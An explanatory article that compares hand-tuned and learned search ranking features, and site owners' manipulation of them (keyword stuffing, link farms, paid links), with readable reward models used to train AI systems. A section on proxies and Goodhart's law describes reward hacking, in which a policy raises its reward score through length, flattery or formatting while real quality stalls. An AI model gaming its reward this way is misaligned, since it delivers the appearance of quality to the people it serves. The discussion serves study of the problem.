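# Lessons from search ranking for hand-tuned and learned reward features

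## What do a search ranking formula and a reward model have in common?

A web search engine answers a query by scoring the pages that might match it and listing them in order of score. The function that computes the score, called a ranker, uses features, which are measured properties of a page or of its match with the query, such as whether a query word appears in the title, how many other pages link to the page, and how old the page is. Google calls them "signals". Engineers at the first search companies chose both the features and the weight each one carried. During the 2000s, Microsoft, Yahoo and others began to use trained models to set these weights, and later models took over more of the work. Meanwhile, website owners changed their pages and links to rank higher, a practice called search engine optimization (SEO).

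A reward model does a comparable job in training an AI system. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, and training then changes the AI system so that its responses earn higher numbers. The system being trained, which maps prompts to responses, is called the policy. Most reward models are neural networks whose inner workings people can't read directly, but researchers have begun to build some from features that people can name, inspect and edit, much as search engineers once did. A reward built this way is called a readable reward. Search companies have almost three decades of experience with readable scores and with people who exploit them.

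### How each one turns features into a score

Chris Burges, who led much of Microsoft's early work on ranking, describes how a ranker works in *RankNet*, Microsoft's retrospective on that work. A ranker takes a list of numbers, called the feature vector, and maps it to a single number. Each number in the list measures one aspect of how well a page fits the query. In the simplest case, the mapping is a weighted sum, and a feature's weight determines how much that feature counts.

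Suppose a toy ranker gives 3 points for having the query word in the title and 1 point for every factor of ten in the number of incoming links. A page with the word in its title and 100 links scores 3 + 2 = 5. A page without the word but with 10,000 links scores 4 and comes second. If the engineers double the weight on links, the scores become 7 and 8 and the order flips. The owner of the second page can also flip the order under the original weights by adding the word to the title, which raises the page's score from 4 to 7 whether or not the page is any more useful.

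An ordinary reward model ends in nearly the same step. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually start from a language model and attach a small linear layer to its final hidden state. The hidden state is the list of numbers the network uses to represent the text it has just processed. The linear layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers, so they are the features, but nobody chose or named them.

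The usual way to train against a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and fit a reward model to them. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from the language model, now called the policy, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most versions also subtract a penalty from the score as the policy drifts from the original model. The standard measure of drift is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text.

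*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) draws an explicit parallel with search, in which the prompt corresponds to the query and the response to the page. The language model corresponds to the retriever, the fast first stage that fetches candidate pages, and the reward model to the reranker, the slower stage that puts them in order. The parallel fits best when a fixed language model writes a batch of responses and the reward model picks the best one. Once training starts, the language model also plays the role of the people who write the pages, because what it produces now depends on what scored well before.

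Site owners were adapting to the score from the start. Brin and Page (1998) already complained in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, the paper that introduced Google, about advertisers who tried to mislead automated search engines. A site owner adapts by guessing from where a page lands in the results, while a policy adapts because the training algorithm scores its responses and changes its parameters accordingly, thousands of times over.

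### Two choices inside "hand-tuned versus learned"

Designing a search ranking formula or a reward model involves deciding who or what defines the features, and who or what sets their weights. The two answers can differ, but writers on both subjects tend to treat them as a single choice between hand-tuned and learned scores.

| Who defines the features? | Who sets the weights? | Example |
|---|---|---|
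| People | People | Google's 1998 prototype |
| People | Training | Boosted trees at Bing |
| Training, and people name the features afterwards | Training, and people can edit the weights afterwards | Reward models built on sparse autoencoders |
| Training, and the features stay unnamed | Training | Neural rerankers; ordinary reward models |

Google's prototype is in the top row. Brin and Page decided what to count (the type and closeness of word matches, the text of incoming links, and a link-based measure of a page's importance) and combined the results through lookup tables and many tunable parameters. The nearest equivalent among rewards is a rubric, a list of written criteria with a weight on each, although a trained model usually judges whether a response meets each criterion.

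Bing's boosted-tree ranker still used hand-made features, but an algorithm learned how to combine them. This kind of ranker adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. At each fork in a tree, a page goes left or right depending on whether a feature exceeds a threshold, and training picks both the feature and the threshold. A feature's "weight" is less well defined than in a weighted sum, since the feature can matter a great deal for one page and not at all for another. People can still read every input, but the combined effect of hundreds of trees is harder to follow.

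The line between hand-made and learned features is also less clear than the table suggests. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* (Chapelle and Chang, 2011) describes data with 700 features, some of which were the outputs of classifiers trained to identify spam, language and adult content. People chose to include spam as a feature, but the classifier learned how to recognize it through training. The features also included BM25, a text-matching formula that had once been used as a ranking function on its own.

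In the third row the order of work reverses, with features learned first and named afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many thousands. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained one, fitted a weight for each feature to preference data, and then had GPT-4o describe the features from the texts that activate them. These descriptions interpret a sample of examples and may be wrong. The reward is once again a plain weighted sum, so a developer can change a feature's weight by hand. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. It starts with a chosen property, such as whether a response properly corrects a false statement, and then trains a probe to detect it.

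Nothing in the bottom row has a name. Jin and colleagues write a neural reranker's score as $w \cdot \mathrm{Enc}(q, d)$, where an encoder network turns the query $q$ and the page $d$ into a list of numbers and a learned layer $w$ weights them. If $q$ is a prompt and $d$ is a response, the same formula describes the reward model in Lambert's account.

### The training formula that both fields use

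Learning the weights requires a measure of how wrong the current scores are, and search ranking and reward modelling came to use the same one.

In search it came with RankNet, a neural ranker that Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, trained on 11,336 queries from a commercial search engine, with 569 features for each pairing of a query and a page. Human raters had graded pages on a five-point scale. For two pages with different grades under the same query, the ranker computes scores $s_i$ and $s_j$ and converts their difference into a probability that page $i$ belongs above page $j$:

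$$P(i \text{ above } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_i - s_j)$$

If the raters did put $i$ above $j$, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_i - s_j) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

Reward modelling starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical account of paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. Substituting $p_i = e^{s_i}$ and dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{s_i}$ gives the sigmoid of $s_i - s_j$. The developer trains the reward model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible by minimizing the negative logarithm of this probability. That negative logarithm is RankNet's loss, with the preferred response in place of page $i$ and the rejected one in place of page $j$.

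If the preferred item scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the difference is 1, the sigmoid gives a probability of 0.731, and the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference. Tied scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. If the preferred item scores 1 and the rejected one scores 2, the probability falls to 0.269 and the loss rises to 1.313.

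The slope of the loss determines how strongly training pushes the scores. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) shows that each pair pushes its two scores equally in opposite directions. In the example, the push is 0.269 when the order is right and 0.731 when it is wrong, so a wrongly ordered pair moves the scores almost three times as much. LambdaMART, Microsoft's boosted-tree ranker, multiplied this push by how much swapping the two pages would change a quality measure weighted towards the top of the results.

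RankNet and reward models both use the Bradley-Terry model, but for years researchers only partly recognized the connection. Burges and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry in 2005, but thought the assumption of underlying strengths too restrictive, since no set of strengths can reproduce a ranking that is completely certain. By 2018, *Deep Neural Network for Learning to Rank Query-Text Pairs* called RankNet's probability the Bradley-Terry model. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) remarks that people who work on ranking often use the loss without mentioning the model. The raw data differ a little, because RankNet's raters graded single pages while annotators for reward models usually compare two responses directly. But Burges points out that RankNet needs only the pairs, so direct preferences would also work.

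Because the loss depends only on two scores, it works equally well with hand-made features, sparse autoencoder features and the unnamed features of a neural network. Three of the four rows in the table can use the same loss. Whether a score is readable or opaque therefore depends on what goes into it and how the ranker or reward model combines those inputs, not on the training formula.

The two fields differ in how they use the score. A search engine uses it only to sort results. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model, too, only has to get the order of responses right. That holds when the reward model is used to pick the best response from a batch. It is less clearly true of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales,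 with $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Doubling every reward doesn't change the order, but it has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the policy moves further from where it began.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A search ranking formula and a reward model each compute a proxy, a measurable score that is optimized in place of the quality people actually want. A proxy can fail even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Brin and Page describe a major search engine that answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing a three-word insult to the president and a picture. Standard text matching favoured pages whose words resembled the query, so a page with almost no other words matched very closely.

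Optimization makes such failures more common. Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, is best known in a later paraphrase that Lambert quotes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant, whose analysis *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes, separate four ways in which this happens:

- regressional: picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors;
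- extremal: the tie between score and quality breaks at values far outside the usual range;
- causal: raising something that merely accompanies quality leaves the quality where it was;
- adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the measure.

Site owners are the most natural example of the adversarial case, but a policy can exploit a reward model without adversarial aims. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* attributes the gap between proxy and quality to the proxy itself and says the gap widens under optimization pressure, whatever the optimizer intends.

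The result in training is reward hacking, in which the proxy keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), finds that the most common form occurs at the level of features. Long answers, flattery and tidy formatting tend to accompany high scores, and producing more of them is easier than reasoning better. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas a policy that hacks its reward may score well on every new prompt even though the reward never quite measured quality correctly.

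Researchers can observe this in experiments by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller ones to imitate it. Gao and colleagues (2023) did this and found that reward from the large model at first rose with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and later declined. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of preference data. The gain a policy can achieve grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the permitted divergence. When data are the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent.

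Faulty proxies also differ in kind. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes Pan and colleagues' three categories: misweighting, scope errors and ontological errors. Misweighting gives the right features the wrong proportions, as when the toy ranker gives links too little credit. A scope error measures too narrow a range, such as only the opening of a long response. An ontological error measures something other than what matters, such as incoming links instead of reputation. Misweighting is easy to fix when people can edit the weights. Editing weights helps much less when owners can buy links, because lowering the weight on links also discounts the honest ones, and the ranker still has no feature that measures reputation.

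## How did hand-weighted search ranking work?

The formula that Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published in 1998 shows hand-weighting in its simplest form. Google has since added many more features, including some that come from neural networks, but court exhibits from 2025 show that engineers still shaped most of its features with curves they could read and redraw.

### The 1998 formula

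Google's software recorded each occurrence of a word on a page, which Brin and Page call a "hit". Each hit had a type, such as title, web address, large body text, small body text or anchor text. Anchor text is the wording of a link, and Google credited it to the page the link led to. A page could therefore rank for words that appeared nowhere on it if other sites used those words in links to it. Google measured font size relative to the rest of the page, so an owner gained nothing by enlarging all the text.

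For a one-word query, the ranker scored a page in four steps:

1. Count the page's hits of each type.
2. Convert each count into a "count-weight", which rises in proportion to the count at first and then tapers off, until further hits add nothing.
3. Multiply each count-weight by the "type-weight" for that type of hit, and add up the products. This sum, a dot product, is the page's information retrieval (IR) score.
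4. Combine the IR score with PageRank, a measure of the page's importance, to get the final score.

With $n_t$ for the number of hits of type $t$, $c$ for the tapering curve and $w_t$ for the type-weight, step 3 is

$$\mathrm{IR} = \sum_t w_t \, c(n_t)$$

Brin and Page didn't publish their weights or the exact curve, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the type-weights are 10 for the title, 8 for anchor text and 1 for body text. The count-weight is 1 for one hit, 2 for two, 2.6 for three, and 3 for four or more. A page with the query word once in its title, in two incoming links and three times in its body scores 10 + 16 + 2.6 = 28.6. A page with the word 500 times in its body and nowhere else scores 3, the same as if the word appeared there four times.

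For queries with several words, the ranking also depended on how close together the words appeared. The ranker matched up nearby hits and sorted each match into one of ten proximity bins, from an exact phrase to "not even close". Every combination of type and bin had its own weight, so the five types listed above would already need fifty weights.

Brin and Page wanted a formula in which "no particular factor can have too much influence". The taper helps by limiting how much repetition can add to a page's score, but they still had to choose all the weights by hand, which they called "something of a black art". To help with this, a debug mode displayed the numbers behind each result beside it. They also saved trusted users' ratings of search results, so after changing the formula they could rerun those searches and see how the change affected the rated results. They called this method "far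 from perfect".

### PageRank

The hits measure how well a page matches a query, but they don't indicate whether anyone thinks the page is worth reading. For that, Brin and Page treated links as something like academic citations, with two refinements. A link from an important page counts for more than a link from an obscure one, and a page with many outgoing links passes less importance through each of them. If pages $T_1$ to $T_n$ link to page $A$, and $C(T)$ is the number of links going out of page $T$, then

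$$PR(A) = (1-d) + d\left(\frac{PR(T_1)}{C(T_1)} + \dots + \frac{PR(T_n)}{C(T_n)}\right)$$

The damping factor $d$ lies between 0 and 1, and Brin and Page usually set it to 0.85. The definition is circular, since each page's PageRank depends on the PageRanks of other pages. The computer therefore starts from a guess and applies the equation to every page repeatedly until the values settle. In 1998 this took a few hours for 26 million pages on a medium-sized workstation.

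In a web of three pages where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A, the values settle at 1.16 for A, 0.64 for B and 1.19 for C when $d = 0.85$. A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores higher because C, the highest-ranked page, links only to A, while A splits its importance between B and C.

Brin and Page also explain PageRank with a "random surfer" who keeps clicking links, occasionally gets bored, and starts again on a random page. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there. The printed equation gives values that add up to the number of pages, which is 3 in the example above, so they must be divided by 3 to become probabilities. The chance of boredom at each step is $1-d$, or 15 percent, although the paper gives it as $d$.

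Brin and Page say that a high PageRank put a study of how phone use distracts drivers at the top of their prototype's results for "cellular phone". They were pleased with this, and remarked that a search engine paid to show phone advertisements would have had trouble justifying it. Site owners need links to raise PageRank, rather than repeated words, and some later got them from link farms, groups of sites built to link to one another.

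### Why the curves flatten

BM25, a text-matching formula from the 1990s, has a published curve that behaves much like the taper in Google's count-weights. If a query word appears $tf$ times on a page, its contribution is

$$\frac{tf\,(k+1)}{tf + k}$$

multiplied by a weight that is larger for rarer words. The page's score is the sum over all the words in the query. The constant $k$ controls how soon the curve flattens, and values between 1.2 and 2 usually work well. The full formula also scales down the counts on pages that are longer than average.

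The table compares this curve, at $k = 1.2$, with a plain count and a logarithm.

| Occurrences | Plain count | 1 + ln(count) | BM25 curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.69 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.30 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.61 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.91 | 2.20 |

Going from 10 occurrences to 100 raises the BM25 value by only about 11 percent, and the value never exceeds $k + 1 = 2.2$, however often the term occurs. This flattening towards a ceiling is called saturation. The logarithm also rises more and more slowly, but it has no ceiling.

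Saturation in BM25 comes from the assumptions that a page either is or isn't about the topic a word stands for, and that the number of occurrences matters only as evidence of this. The first few occurrences are strong evidence. Later ones add less and less, because they can at most make it certain that the page is about the topic. Under these assumptions the ideal weight starts at zero, rises with the count and levels off, and BM25 uses a simple formula with that shape. Defence against spam was not the main purpose of the design.

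However, the ceiling limits what an owner can gain from any one feature. Suppose a query has two equally rare words. A page that uses each of them twice scores 2 × 1.375 = 2.75, and a page that leaves one out can't match that score no matter how often it repeats the other. An owner who has pushed one feature close to its ceiling can raise the page's score much further only through a different feature, which may be harder to fake. Engineers can also work out in advance the most that a faulty feature could add to a page's score. But the ranker can no longer distinguish between pages near the ceiling, even when the difference between them is real.

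Features that don't depend on the query need curves as well. PageRank and link counts vary so widely that a plain weighted sum would let a few famous sites win almost every search. *Relevance Weighting for Query Independent Evidence* (2005) presents a method that uses training data to work out what shape of curve such a feature needs, and whether the ranker needs the feature at all. It may not need a feature that overlaps with another. For example, a page with a high PageRank usually has many incoming links, so a ranker that adds both may count the same evidence twice. The paper settles on sigmoids, S-shaped curves that level off at both ends, for PageRank, the number of incoming links, URL length and the number of clicks needed to reach the page.

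### Google's features in 2025

Much of what the public knows about Google's later ranking comes from an antitrust case. The U.S. Department of Justice and a group of states sued the company in 2020, and in 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The court then had to decide whether to make Google share ranking data with competitors. Two Google engineers, Pandu Nayak and Hyung-Jin Kim, explained the system to the company's expert witness, James Allan, and notes of both calls became exhibits. The notes are summaries, and the public versions black out the example curves. Google was arguing against sharing its features, so it had a reason to stress how much engineering had gone into them.

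The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) reports more than 100 raw features. Google combines these into fewer top-level features, which produce a page's final score. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta compares a top-level feature to the capstone of a pyramid, with layers of simpler features beneath it.

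The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) names three broad groups:

- **Topicality** measures how well a page fits the query. Its main ingredients are the text of incoming links, the words on the page, and how long earlier users stayed there before returning to the results.
- **Navboost** records how often users click on a page for a given query.
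- **Quality** measures how trustworthy a page is, and mostly stays the same from one query to the next.

PageRank is now one input to quality. Kim describes it as a measure of distance from a known good source, which isn't what the 1998 equation computes.

According to Kim, almost every feature is "hand-crafted", apart from those based on large neural networks. Engineers typically look at data, choose a sigmoid or another curve, and work out where its threshold should be. For most features, this hand-crafting involves fitting the curve by regression, using page content, user clicks and human raters' judgements. At the extreme, an engineer looks at the data and picks the midpoint by hand. Kim says engineers fit curves at every level, from raw features up, and plot the results.

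A sigmoid with midpoint $m$ and width $s$ converts a raw value $x$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-m)/s}}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $x$ is the number of sites linking to a page, $m$ is 50 and $s$ is 10. A page with 20 linking sites gets 0.05, one with 80 gets 0.95, and one with 800 gets 1.00. If engineers decide that links from 80 sites are too easy to arrange, they can raise the midpoint $m$ to 100. The page with 80 drops to 0.12, while the page with 800 stays at 1.00. The engineers can predict both effects before making the change.

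Nayak's description is a little different. In that account, each top-level feature is a linear combination of the logarithms of raw features:

$$S = w_1 \log x_1 + w_2 \log x_2 + \dots$$

Multiplying a raw feature by ten therefore always adds the same amount to the score, regardless of its starting value or the other features. But a logarithm has no upper limit, so limiting a feature's influence requires a sigmoid or a similar function. The two sets of notes don't explain where Google uses each curve.

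Nayak also says that Google designs its features to be monotonic, meaning that a higher value always moves a page in the same direction. Raw measurements often aren't monotonic. For example, a newer page is usually better for last night's football score but not for a turkey recipe, so a monotonic feature has to combine the page's age with information about the query.

These older features mostly determine which pages reach the deep-learning models. Nayak testified that a query might match as many as ten million pages, of which Google retrieves tens of thousands (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Google then uses a score based on topicality, PageRank, location, Navboost and other features to cut these to a few hundred. Deep-learning models adjust the scores of the remaining pages. One such model, RankEmbed, also helps with retrieval.

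### Finding and repairing a fault

Google has a modern version of the 1998 debug mode. During the January call, Nayak typed "james allan umass" into Google and opened an internal window that showed how the system had expanded the query, for instance by expanding "umass" to University of Massachusetts. A table then listed the ten results with a score for each top-level feature and a total, which Google calls "Final IR". The tool can also compare any two results side by side and show where their scores differ.

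Comparing two pages' scores feature by feature is most useful when the total score is a sum. The gap between the totals is then exactly the sum of the gaps on each feature, so an engineer can see which feature put the wrong page on top. If that feature combines others, the engineer can compare the pages on those too.

Signal v. Noise's *Amit Singhal and Google's secret search sauce* quotes a newspaper account of one such repair. In 2005 a Google product manager complained that the query "teak patio Palo Alto" didn't return a local shop called the Teak Patio. Amit Singhal, who ran the ranking team, opened the internal program and found that the formulas gave too little weight to links from other sites about Palo Alto. The table uses invented scores to show how such a fault might look.

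| Feature | Shop | Competing page | Shop after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word match | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| All incoming links | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Links from Palo Alto sites | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **6.3** | **7.0** | **7.5** |

The shop has the right kind of links, but at their current weight they add almost nothing to its score. Multiplying that weight by five moves the shop to first place and leaves the competing page's score unchanged.

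Monotonicity also narrows the search for a fault. If a page falls in the results after gaining good links, the engineer can rule out the link feature as the cause. Without that guarantee, a rise or a fall in any feature could have caused the drop. Thresholds help with faults that affect only some pages, because moving a threshold mainly changes the scores of pages near it.

Sometimes the problem is the feature itself rather than its weight. The U.S. Department of Justice's notes of the Nayak call mention an early feature that compared how often Google showed a link with how often users clicked it. People tend to click whatever is at the top, so the feature favored pages that already ranked well and would have reinforced the existing order. Lowering its weight would have reduced the useful information along with the error, so an engineer instead built a new version that accounted for each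 link's position.

Singhal, the head of Google's ranking team, gives a related reason for not correcting individual results by hand in *Introduction to Google Ranking* (2008), a post on the company's blog. A bad result often reflects a weakness in the formula, and fixing the formula improves results for a whole class of queries. Singhal says that Google made about ten ranking changes a week and that its engineers understood "exactly why" a page ranked where it did.

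Engineers can explain a single search result more easily than they can predict how a change will affect all the others. When a search for "French Revolution" returned too many pages about the French presidential election, Google gave more weight to pages with the exact phrase. But a new weight on phrases affects every query that contains one. *The perils of tweaking Google by hand* (2007) quotes a report that the ranker had "many thousands of interlocking equations", and that Google tested its engineers' changes to make sure they did more good than harm. Engineers can read a formula to see where to fix a problem, but they have to measure results across many queries to know whether the fix was worth making.

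The replay of saved ratings in 1998 was an early form of that measurement, but it covered only searches that a trusted user had happened to rate. It also tested each new formula on pages that people had written while the old one was in use, so it couldn't predict how site owners would respond to the change. Nayak says Google has retired some features because changes in the web made them less effective.

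## How did websites exploit ranking features, and did the repairs hold?

Site owners deliberately caused some of the changes in the web that made Google's features less reliable. They worked out which measured properties raised a page's ranking and produced more of them, and search companies changed their rankers in response. Over about 25 years, the manipulation shifted from the words on a page to links, then to cheap articles published in bulk, and then to the reputation of whole websites. Most repairs made one method less profitable, at least for a while, but the people who used it usually found another feature they could fake or buy.

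### The SEO industry

SEO was a $76 billion business in 2023, according to an estimate in Fortune (2024). Such figures depend on what counts as SEO, since agencies, software firms and companies' own staff all do some of it. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Lewandowski and colleagues that at least 80 percent of web pages use SEO in some form. Lewandowski and colleagues looked for 41 signs of it, including SEO plugins and fast loading.

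Google permits much of this work and helps with it. It advises developers on marking up their pages and offers a tool for making sites load faster, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes of the call with Pandu Nayak. Google also told developers that it would rank mobile-friendly sites highly in searches from phones, so the incentive to rank well also served users. Practitioners call permitted methods "white hat" and forbidden ones "black hat". Black-hat methods include hiding text from readers, showing the search engine a different page from the one visitors see, and buying links to raise a page's PageRank.

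*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2004) defines web spam as actions intended to mislead search engines and give pages a higher ranking than they deserve. A ranker can't directly measure what a site owner intends or what ranking a page deserves, so it has to infer both from features. A site owner who puts a common question in a heading and answers it underneath may be helping readers, chasing a ranking, or both.

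SEO practitioners can't see a page's score, but they can run experiments and track its position. A shop with 100 similar product pages might rewrite the titles of 50 and leave the rest alone. If the rewritten pages rise three places on average and the others rise one, the new titles probably account for about two of the three places. The shop needs the unchanged pages for comparison because Google may change its ranker during the test. In March 2026, for example, Google released an anti-spam update three days before a broader ranking update (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*).

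Copying the top-ranked page takes less effort than experimenting. In *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics*, Vasilisky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2020) took 9,986 pages that matched 200 test queries well in a 2009 crawl of the web, and looked up older copies from each month of 2008. Over the year, the pages came to use more of the query words. Pages that reached first place after ranking lower for at least three months had become more similar to the previous month's winner. Students had behaved the same way when they competed to get short texts ranked highly by a hidden formula.

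The evidence from the real web is weaker than that from the students. Vasilisky and colleagues had no proof that the page owners cared about these queries, and they ranked the pages with their own text-matching formula. They also selected pages that matched well in 2009, so earlier copies would tend to match less well even if the owners had edited them at random.

### Keyword stuffing

Early search engines relied heavily on how often a page used the words in a query. The count tracked relevance because people who write about a subject tend to name it repeatedly. It was also easy to fake, since a site owner could paste in a word hundreds of times, often in the same colour as the background. Lecture slides by Weikum and Spaniol show that the practice spread to web addresses and link text, with examples including an address that begins "buy-canon-rebel-20d-lens-case" and a link whose text is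 just "free, great deals, cheap, inexpensive, cheap, free". Owners also filled the keywords tag, a list in a page's code that readers never see.

BM25 and Google's 1998 ranking formula gave less credit for each repetition of a word, so the five-hundredth added little or nothing. Search engines also used anchor text, the wording of links, from other people's pages, which a site's owner had less control over. The keywords tag could not be repaired, and Google confirmed in 2009 that its web ranking ignored it.

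These repairs did honest sites little harm, though a thorough page could no longer stand out by its word count alone, and a good new page with no incoming links had no anchor text to help it. Repeating one word no longer helped, but site owners could still gain by covering many different words or by making a separate page for every phrase people might search for. Google's 2012 announcement of its Penguin update still used a keyword-stuffed page as an example of what the update targeted.

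People could also manipulate anchor text. In the early 2000s, a group of bloggers linked to George W. Bush's official biography with the words "miserable failure", and the biography became Google's first result for that phrase. Google changed its ranker in 2007 to stop most such pranks. People with money at stake had more reason and more means to acquire links than the bloggers did.

### What a link farm could earn

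A link was good evidence of quality when most people linked only to pages they found useful. But every page received a small amount of PageRank, because the random surfer might land on it by chance. A link farm collected these small amounts and sent them to one page.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best design for a link farm. It has a target page that the spammer wants to rank and $k$ boosting pages that exist only to support it. Every boosting page links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Let $N$ be the number of pages on the web and $c$ the damping factor, which Brin and Page called $d$. This version of PageRank divides the 1998 values by $N$, so an average page has a PageRank of $1/N$.

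If no outside page links to the farm, a boosting page's PageRank $b$ has two sources. One is the random jump, and the other is its share of what the target $p$ passes on:

$$b = \frac{1-c}{N} + \frac{c\,p}{k}$$

The target gets the same amount from random jumps, plus everything that the $k$ boosting pages pass on:

$$p = \frac{1-c}{N} + c\,k\,b$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

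$$p = \frac{1-c}{N} + \frac{ck(1-c)}{N} + c^2 p$$

Moving $c^2 p$ to the left and dividing by $1-c^2$, which equals $(1-c)(1+c)$, leaves

$$p = \frac{ck+1}{(1+c)\,N}$$

With $c = 0.85$ and 1,000 boosting pages, the target has 851/1.85 = 460 times the PageRank of an average page. Each further boosting page adds 0.46 of an average page's PageRank, no matter how large the farm is, so 2,000 boosting pages give about 920. PageRank has no built-in ceiling like the one on word counts, although a ranker can apply a flattening curve to it afterwards.

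The arrangement of the links also matters. The table follows from the same equations.

| Arrangement, with 1,000 boosting pages per farm | Target's PageRank (average page = 1) |
|---|---|
| Target links to nothing | 128 |
| Target links back to its boosting pages | 460 |
| Two farms whose targets link only to each other | 851 each |

A target page gains by linking back to its boosting pages because they return most of the PageRank they receive. Two cooperating spammers can do better if their targets link only to each other. The targets then pass no PageRank to the boosting pages, which don't need to rank. The two farms together have the same total PageRank as before, but more of it ends up on the two targets.

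Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list the costs as domain registration, hosting, hardware and time. If a boosting page cost 10 cents a year to run, the farm with 1,000 of them would cost $100 a year. Spammers could also place "hijacked" links on pages they didn't own, such as open bulletin boards and web directories. Suppose an outside page's PageRank, divided by its number of outgoing links, equals the PageRank of an average page. By the paper's formula, a link from that page is worth about 6.7 boosting pages.

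Link spammers may already have changed their methods by the time the mathematics was published. Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* objects that good link spammers no longer connected their pages to one another, and instead got links from as many pages as possible. Such scattered links are harder to tell from honest ones than links within a tightly connected group, which leave a pattern that a search engine can look for.

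### TrustRank, paid links and Penguin

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed TrustRank, which removes the PageRank that every page gets by default and that link farms depend on. Experts first pick a small set of reputable sites, called seeds. TrustRank then runs a version of PageRank in which the random surfer always restarts from a seed instead of an arbitrary page. Trust spreads outwards along links and weakens with each step.

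In the farm above, the term $(1-c)/N$ disappears from both equations, leaving $b = cp/k$ and $p = ckb$, so $p = c^2 p$. The only solution is $p = 0$, however many boosting pages the farm has. The target can gain trust only through links from outside the farm, so a spammer has to get links from pages that the seeds support, directly or indirectly. On data from the search engine AltaVista, fewer than 200 seed sites were enough to filter out spam from a significant fraction of the web.

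Some honest sites were at a disadvantage because they were far from any seed. Wu, Goel and Davison point out in *Topical TrustRank* that a seed set may cover some topics poorly and that the method favours larger communities. A good site about an obscure hobby could therefore look less trustworthy than a mediocre one about business. They divided the seeds by topic, calculated trust separately for each topic, and combined the results. Google has never said that it adopted TrustRank, but the engineer Hyung-Jin Kim has described today's PageRank as distance from a known good source, which is a similar idea.

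Websites can still exploit a ranking system that passes trust along links if trusted sites sell links. Google's rules allow sites to sell links as advertising if the links are tagged as ones search engines should not count. Many buyers wanted untagged links. In February 2011 The New York Times reported that the American retailer J. C. Penney had held top positions for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding" with the help of paid links on many unrelated websites. The company denied authorizing the links. Google lowered the company's rankings by hand within days, but only after a journalist had asked about them.

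Penguin, which Google launched in April 2012, automated part of this work. It lowered the rankings of sites that appeared to have broken Google's rules, especially its rules on links. Google said the change noticeably affected about 3 percent of searches in English. A site that had bought links now risked losing more than it had gained from them.

The penalty had a serious flaw, because owners don't control who links to them. Some honest businesses had hired an agency without knowing how it got its links. Others feared that a competitor would buy bad links to their site, a tactic known as negative SEO. In October 2012 Google introduced a tool that let owners ask it to ignore particular links, so honest owners had to take time to review links that other people had made. Owners who cleaned up their links couldn't recover until Google ran Penguin again, which once took almost two years.

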